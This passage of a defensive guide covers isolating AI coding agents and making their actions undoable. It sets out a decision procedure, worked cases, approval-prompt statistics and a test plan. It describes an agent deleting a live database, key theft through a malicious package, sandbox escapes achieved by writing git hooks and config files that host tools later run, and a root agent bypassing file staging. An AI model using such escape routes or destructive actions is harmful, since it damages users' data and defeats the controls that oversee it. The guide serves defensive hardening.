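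Someone also has to practise restoring the backup, preferably into a separate database so that a mistake does no harm. Railway warns that restoring one of its volume backups removes any newer backups, so a customer who restores last week's backup could lose yesterday's. Railway does keep the replaced volume, which gives the customer another chance to recover the data.

Deletion should take effect only after a delay, however the request arrives, and the delay has to be long enough for someone to notice. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday, before many offices reopen. The agent must not be able to end the delay early. The delay covers only the kind of deletion the host has built it for. An agent with the database password can delete every row without touching the volume, and the host will see only ordinary database traffic. Continuous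 backups that can restore the database to any chosen minute protect against this.

Before a destructive action, the agent should do a dry run, which shows what a command would change without running it for real. Patil and colleagues mention that Amazon's cloud and Kubernetes offer dry runs for some commands, and suggest that services let users preview the result and approve it. For a database, counting the rows that match a deletion's conditions is often enough. If the user expects 12 test accounts and the count is 40,000, something is wrong. In the PocketOS case, a preview that named the live database could have exposed the agent's mistake. The data may change between the preview and the real command, so the command should stop if the row count no longer matches the preview.

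Human approval is most valuable for actions that remain irreversible after all this, but sorting actions this way may not reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval policies to recorded agent sessions. In the 1,209 sessions without an attack, requiring approval for every action that changed something would have produced 1,895 prompts. Their own policy, which requires approval unless an action is harmless or exactly reversible, would have produced 1,904.

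The paper's policy stopped to ask before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify that action, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. It did better because it treated a web request as a possible leak once the agent had read data. A policy that asked only about high-severity actions would have reduced the prompts to 1,087 but stopped to ask in only 9 of the attacks. The recordings came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody tested whether people would have answered the prompts correctly.

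A better way to reduce prompts is to make more actions reversible, for instance by saving old values automatically, and let the agent perform them without asking. The remaining prompts should show the system, the number of records and what the user couldn't recover. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name before a deletion. That helps on a website, but an agent that calls the service directly can supply the name too. The approval has to come through something the agent can't use, such as a separate login or the user's phone.

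## Combining isolation with undo and testing the result

Isolation and undo have to be planned together, because choosing them separately can easily leave a gap, such as a microVM with no backup of the folder it can write to. Someone must be able to restore any database the agent's code can change. If nobody can reverse an action, the agent's permissions have to prevent it or keep the worst result tolerable.

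### A decision procedure

Four questions settle most of the choice.

| Question | Milder answer | Stricter answer |
|---|---|---|
| How hostile may the code be? | The developer's own code and familiar packages: a container or command sandbox | Strangers' code, or an unattended agent that reads web pages: a separate kernel |
| What must it reach? | Files it only reads: a read-only mount | Live systems: narrow keys, which a broker adds outside the sandbox |
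| Whose data is at stake? | Only the developer's: one sandbox can last for several sessions | Other people's: a new sandbox for each session, with one person's data |
| Which effects cannot be undone? | None: let the agent work and review the result | Payments, messages or disclosures: remove the permission or require approval |

NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel wherever possible, which is a reasonable default now that free tools can run a microVM on a laptop. But someone with no protection is better off turning on a command sandbox today than waiting until they have time to set up something stronger.

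Podala Narasimha describes a useful way to check the answers that Willison popularised and Meta formalised as the "Agents Rule of Two". Serious harm typically requires a session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate with or change the outside world. The SSH key theft in the earlier example needed a malicious package, a readable key and an open network, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. The check is less useful for accidents, because an agent can delete the wrong folder without any untrusted input.

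You can choose an undo method by listing everything the agent can still change and how to restore each item. Any item you can't restore needs a backup, a narrower permission or an approval step.

The table applies the procedure to three cases.

| | Developer's laptop | Data analysis for many customers | Changes to the real operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | MicroVM with a private copy of the repository | New sandbox with its own kernel for each session | Virtual machine for a rehearsal, then staging on the real disk |
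| Network | Model's service and package registry | None | Model's service and package sources in the rehearsal; package sources only for the real change |
| Credentials | Model key, added by a proxy | None | Model key, added by a proxy; the user alone holds the administrator password |
| Undo | Discard the copy; use Git for accepted changes | Discard the sandbox; keep the originals outside it | Restore the virtual machine; abort the staged changes; restore a full backup |
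| Remaining risk | Secrets inside the project, and harmful code that passes review | Flaws in the isolation software, and wrong answers | Hardware and running services that the rehearsal did not include |

### A developer's agent on a laptop

This developer knows the project but installs packages written by strangers, so some of the code may be hostile. Docker Sandboxes has a "clone mode" that suits this case. As Docker's *Isolation layers* explains, it mounts the developer's repository read-only, and the agent works on a private clone inside the microVM. The developer then fetches the agent's commits as a separate branch:

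```bash
git add -A && git commit -m "before agent session"
sbx create --clone --name tidy claude .
sbx run --name tidy              # the agent works and commits here
git fetch sandbox-tidy           # download its commits for review
```

In the earlier example, the original measurements would have survived, because the agent could have deleted only its own copy.

Clone mode prevents changes to the repository, but the agent can still read files that Git ignores, such as a `.env` file full of passwords, so secrets need to be stored elsewhere. Fetching downloads only commits, and deleting the sandbox deletes any uncommitted work. Clone mode is also unsuitable for deleting files that Git ignores, because Git can't transfer those deletions to the original folder. That job requires a writable mount and a separate backup.

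By default, Docker Sandboxes gives code access to the host's SSH login helper. The private keys stay on the host, but any program in the sandbox can use the helper to log in or sign data with them. A task that doesn't need SSH should run with this access turned off. The default list of permitted sites includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI. Docker suggests checking the list with `sbx policy ls` and removing unneeded entries. The defaults also let programs in the sandbox write text to the host's clipboard, so it is worth checking its contents before pasting them into a terminal.

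For work on native Mac applications, which a Linux microVM can't run, Claude Code's command sandbox is an alternative. It needs these settings in the project's `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/"], "allowRead": ["."] }
  }
}
```

The last setting hides the home folder from shell commands, except for the project. Anthropic warns that the dot refers to `~/.claude` in the user's personal settings file, so putting the setting there would make the project unreadable. Compilers installed in the home folder will also stop working until the developer adds their locations to `allowRead`.

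### A data-analysis feature for many customers

Suppose a company lets customers upload a spreadsheet and ask questions about it, and a model writes Python code to find the answers. Anyone can become a customer, so the company has to expect deliberate attacks. An honest customer's spreadsheet may also contain injected instructions.

The code has to process untrusted input and private data, so the company removes outside communication. The sandbox has no network access and no credentials. The application copies one spreadsheet in and the answer out. Limits on memory, processor time and disk space stop one customer's runaway program from slowing down other customers' programs.

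Undo is simple because the sandbox never holds the only copy of anything. The original spreadsheet stays in storage that the code can't reach, the answer goes into a new file, and the application deletes the sandbox afterwards.

How much of this the company has to build depends on its cloud provider. Podala Narasimha reports that Google's Kubernetes service offers managed gVisor sandboxes, and Microsoft's offers managed Kata virtual machines. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, customers have to install gVisor or Kata and keep it patched themselves.

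The answer can carry an attack out of the sandbox. If the code produces a web page and the application displays it, scripts in the page run in the customer's browser, which, unlike the sandbox, has a network connection. Returning only images and plain tables avoids this. The company also has to consider what it puts in the prompt, because any spreadsheet data there goes to the model's provider, however well the sandbox isolates the code.

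### An agent that must change the real operating system

When the user wants an agent to change the computer itself, the agent can experiment on a copy and then apply only the finished change to the real system. This answers the objection Patil and colleagues raised in the GoEx paper, that isolation fails for such tasks.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to upgrade the web server on a Linux workstation and rewrite its settings in `/etc`.

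1. The developer copies the system into a virtual machine, leaving out personal files and secrets, and takes a snapshot.
2. The agent works there with full administrator rights until the new server runs correctly, including after a restart.
3. The agent writes the whole change as one script. The developer restores the snapshot and runs the script without the agent, to check that it doesn't depend on anything left over from the experiments.
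4. The developer reads the script, backs up the real system and runs the script there with its file changes staged.
5. If the staged changes match those from the rehearsal, the developer commits them and restarts the web server. Otherwise, the developer aborts.

YoloFS can stage the changes on the Linux versions it supports, because it covers the entire file system and only the user can commit. Zhong and colleagues show its review screen listing an added SSH key, a deleted log and a script renamed to `~/.bashrc`, all outside any project folder. The comparison in step 5 makes such a list easier to check. If the rehearsal changed 40 files and the real run changed 41, the developer can check the extra one first.

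The agent shouldn't run during step 4. A program with full administrator rights might be able to mount the disk a second time and bypass YoloFS, so only the reviewed script should have those rights.

Staging also covers only files. The program that manages Linux services runs outside YoloFS, so restarting the web server before the commit would start it with the old files. Changes to disk partitions or device firmware take effect immediately, and aborting doesn't reverse them. Graphics driver changes are hard to rehearse in a virtual machine because it usually has a simulated graphics card. For changes like these, the developer needs a full backup and a way to start the computer if the normal system fails, such as a recovery disk they have already tested.

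On computers without YoloFS, a snapshot of the system disk can replace staging. Changes then take effect before anyone reviews them, but the developer can still restore the earlier state.

### Reviewing files before they leave the sandbox

Files that are harmless inside a sandbox can be dangerous outside it. For example, a build script runs with the developer's full rights the next time the developer builds the project on the host.

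In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe weaknesses of this kind in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load. The vendors have fixed most of these flaws, but the underlying problem remains because developer tools treat many project files as instructions.

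The table draws mainly on Docker's list of files to check.

| Files | When they can run code |
|---|---|
| `.git/hooks/` | When the developer commits, pushes or uses some other Git commands |
| `.vscode/tasks.json`, `.idea/` | When an editor opens the project |
| `.claude/settings.json`, `.codex/config.toml` | When the next agent session starts |
| `Makefile`, `package.json`, `Cargo.toml` | When the developer builds the project or installs its packages |
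| `.github/workflows/`, `.gitlab-ci.yml` | After a push, on the company's build servers |

Git hooks are easy to miss because `git diff` doesn't show them. After a session with a writable mount, the developer can list them with `ls -la .git/hooks/`. Clone mode avoids this problem because the agent can't write to the host's `.git` folder and fetching commits doesn't copy hooks.

Even a careful list will be incomplete. Datadog Security Labs adds development-container settings, environment variables, language start-up files and ordinary executables, and notes that an attacker needs only one hiding place while "a reviewer has to find them all". It is therefore safer to list the folders the task should change and reject everything else. If the agent was fixing a bug in `src` and adding a test, the second command below should print nothing:

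```bash
git diff --stat HEAD sandbox-tidy/main
git diff --name-only HEAD sandbox-tidy/main -- . ':!src' ':!tests'
```

The developer still has to read the changes in `src`, because they will run too. Docker recommends treating them like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. The developer can't review a compiled program by reading it, so they should reject any that the agent returns and build a new one from the reviewed source. Ideally, they should do all this before opening the returned files in an editor or starting another agent session on the host.

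NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* advises committing before the agent starts, so that the reviewer has a clean version to compare against. Otherwise, the agent's changes get mixed up with the developer's unfinished work.

Some sandboxes protect dangerous files automatically, but they can miss some. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime decides which files to protect when it starts, so it doesn't protect the hooks of any repository the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic therefore tells Linux users to review anything an unattended session created, as well as the folders they left writable.

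### When protection gets in the way

A common objection to these protections is that people will turn them off as soon as they interrupt work. Prasakis's informal SideKernel survey supports this. Of its 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents, and only 26 of those (38%) currently used a sandbox. Another seven had stopped using one, and six of those seven said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

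The 33 current and former users reported these difficulties most often:

| Difficulty | People |
|---|---|
| Getting ports and network connections to work | 8 |
| Setting up tools, settings and logins again | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Slow performance | 4 |

Nine of the 26 current sandbox users had no significant difficulties. Among the 35 who had never used a sandbox, lack of awareness was a bigger obstacle than inconvenience. Most had never considered using one and 11 knew of no good options, while only 4 had looked into sandboxing and found it too difficult.

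Prasakis treats these results as informal signals. The respondents came from a personal professional network, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech forums, and the multiple-choice options may have influenced their answers. The 38% is probably too high because many respondents were security specialists. However, seven of the people counted as never having used a sandbox said the one built into their coding tool was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, the share using some form of sandbox would be 49%.

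Larger figures from Anthropic also suggest that people avoid interruptions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Most of those approvals were probably for harmless commands, so Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous ones. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own computers or projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Even so, approval prompts are a weak defence if people see dozens of them a day.

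Isolation can reduce the number of permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, sandboxing cut them by 84% in the company's own use, because commands could run freely inside the boundary. Undo also helps, since a user doesn't need to approve each change to a file that they can easily restore.

People also need to be able to judge the prompts that remain. Codex offers to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files, but accepting would let the command edit any file. With YoloFS, the answer applies to one path, whichever command tries to use it. The user can also allow reading but require approval for changes. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to think harder about a plan, although they may reject one because they dislike the design rather than because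 it is dangerous.

NVIDIA is stricter. It wants approval every time an action would break the isolation rules, and warns that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." This is right for payments and disclosing secrets, where the second action can do as much damage as the first. But requiring approval every time for each new website or folder would produce so many prompts that people would stop reading them.

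Anthropic's solution is auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) replaces most prompts. It blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is large enough that auto mode is a better choice than routinely clicking through prompts. It still let 116 through, so the sandbox and the backups remain necessary.

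Keeping the sandbox convenient also takes work. Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Several people in Prasakis's survey asked for a saved template with their tools already installed. A team can build this template once and share it, which would remove one of the two most common difficulties in the survey.

### A test plan

Settings can look correct without working as intended. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, for example, starts even if its usual settings file is missing, so a normal start doesn't prove that it loaded the user's rules. The tests below check the main protections directly, using only disposable data.

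| Test | Expected result | What a pass does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Read a forbidden dummy file | "No such file" or "permission denied" | That every other secret is hidden, including those in environment variables |
| Contact a forbidden address | The connection fails, and the log records it | That data can't leave through a permitted site |
| Exceed the memory limit | The system stops the program, and the host stays responsive | That limits on disk space or processor time work |
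| Delete disposable data and restore it | Every file matches the original, within an acceptable time | That undo covers other folders, databases or running programs |
| Restore a backup after revoking the agent's credentials | The restored data is complete, and the old credentials no longer work | That older or newer backups are also intact |

The first three tests take a few minutes. This example assumes a sandbox with a 2 GB memory limit that permits `pypi.org` and no other site:

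```bash
# On the host, outside the project:
echo "dummy-secret" > /home/dev/canary.txt

# Inside the sandbox:
cat /home/dev/canary.txt                  # should fail
curl --max-time 10 https://pypi.org       # should work
curl --max-time 10 https://example.com    # should fail
python3 -c 'x = "x" * (5 * 1024**3)'      # should be stopped
```

The permitted site is a control: if both connections fail, the network may be broken, and you can't tell whether the rule works. With Docker Sandboxes, `sbx policy log` should list the blocked request and the reason, according to the University of Cambridge. Repeating the forbidden request with `curl --noproxy '*'` checks that a program can't reach the site by ignoring the proxy.

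The memory test tries to allocate 5 GB because Docker may let a container with a 2 GB limit use another 2 GB of disk space as memory. If the limit isn't working, the test will take the memory from the host, so it is wise to save other work first.

A person should run these commands directly, because a model might refuse to read something that looks like a secret, which would hide a missing restriction. The agent should then try to read the dummy file with its built-in file tool, since some sandboxes cover only shell commands. The University of Vermont says the most common mistake with Claude Code is assuming that its sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

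To test recovery, the developer copies a real folder and stores a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) for each copied file outside the sandbox. After taking a checkpoint, the developer deletes the copy with a shell command inside the sandbox, restores it and compares the checksums. If Git ignores the real folder, it must ignore the copy too. Otherwise the test may pass because Git saved the copy, even though the real files are unprotected. Restore time also depends on the folder's size. If restoring 1 GB takes two minutes, restoring 100 GB at the same speed would take more than three hours.

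The backup test starts while the agent's credentials are still active. The tester uses them to try to delete a disposable backup, and the service should refuse. The tester then revokes the credentials and restores a real backup into a separate database, using an account the agent has never had access to. The restore will fail if it depends on the agent's account. If it succeeds, comparing row counts and looking up a few recent records will reveal an empty or outdated backup.

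Podala Narasimha recommends preparing a single action that revokes an agent's credentials, ends its sessions, cuts off its network and stops it running. The backup test is a good opportunity to practise this. Timing the shutdown would show how long a misbehaving agent could continue after someone decides to stop it.

These tests don't check the kernel or the virtual-machine monitor for flaws, so a sandbox can pass all of them and still have a flaw that lets hostile code escape. Only security updates and specialist testing reduce that risk. The tests are better at finding ordinary mistakes, such as a mount that is too broad or a backup that nobody can restore. An update or a small settings change can introduce such a mistake, so the first three tests should run automatically after every change, and the two recovery tests every few months.
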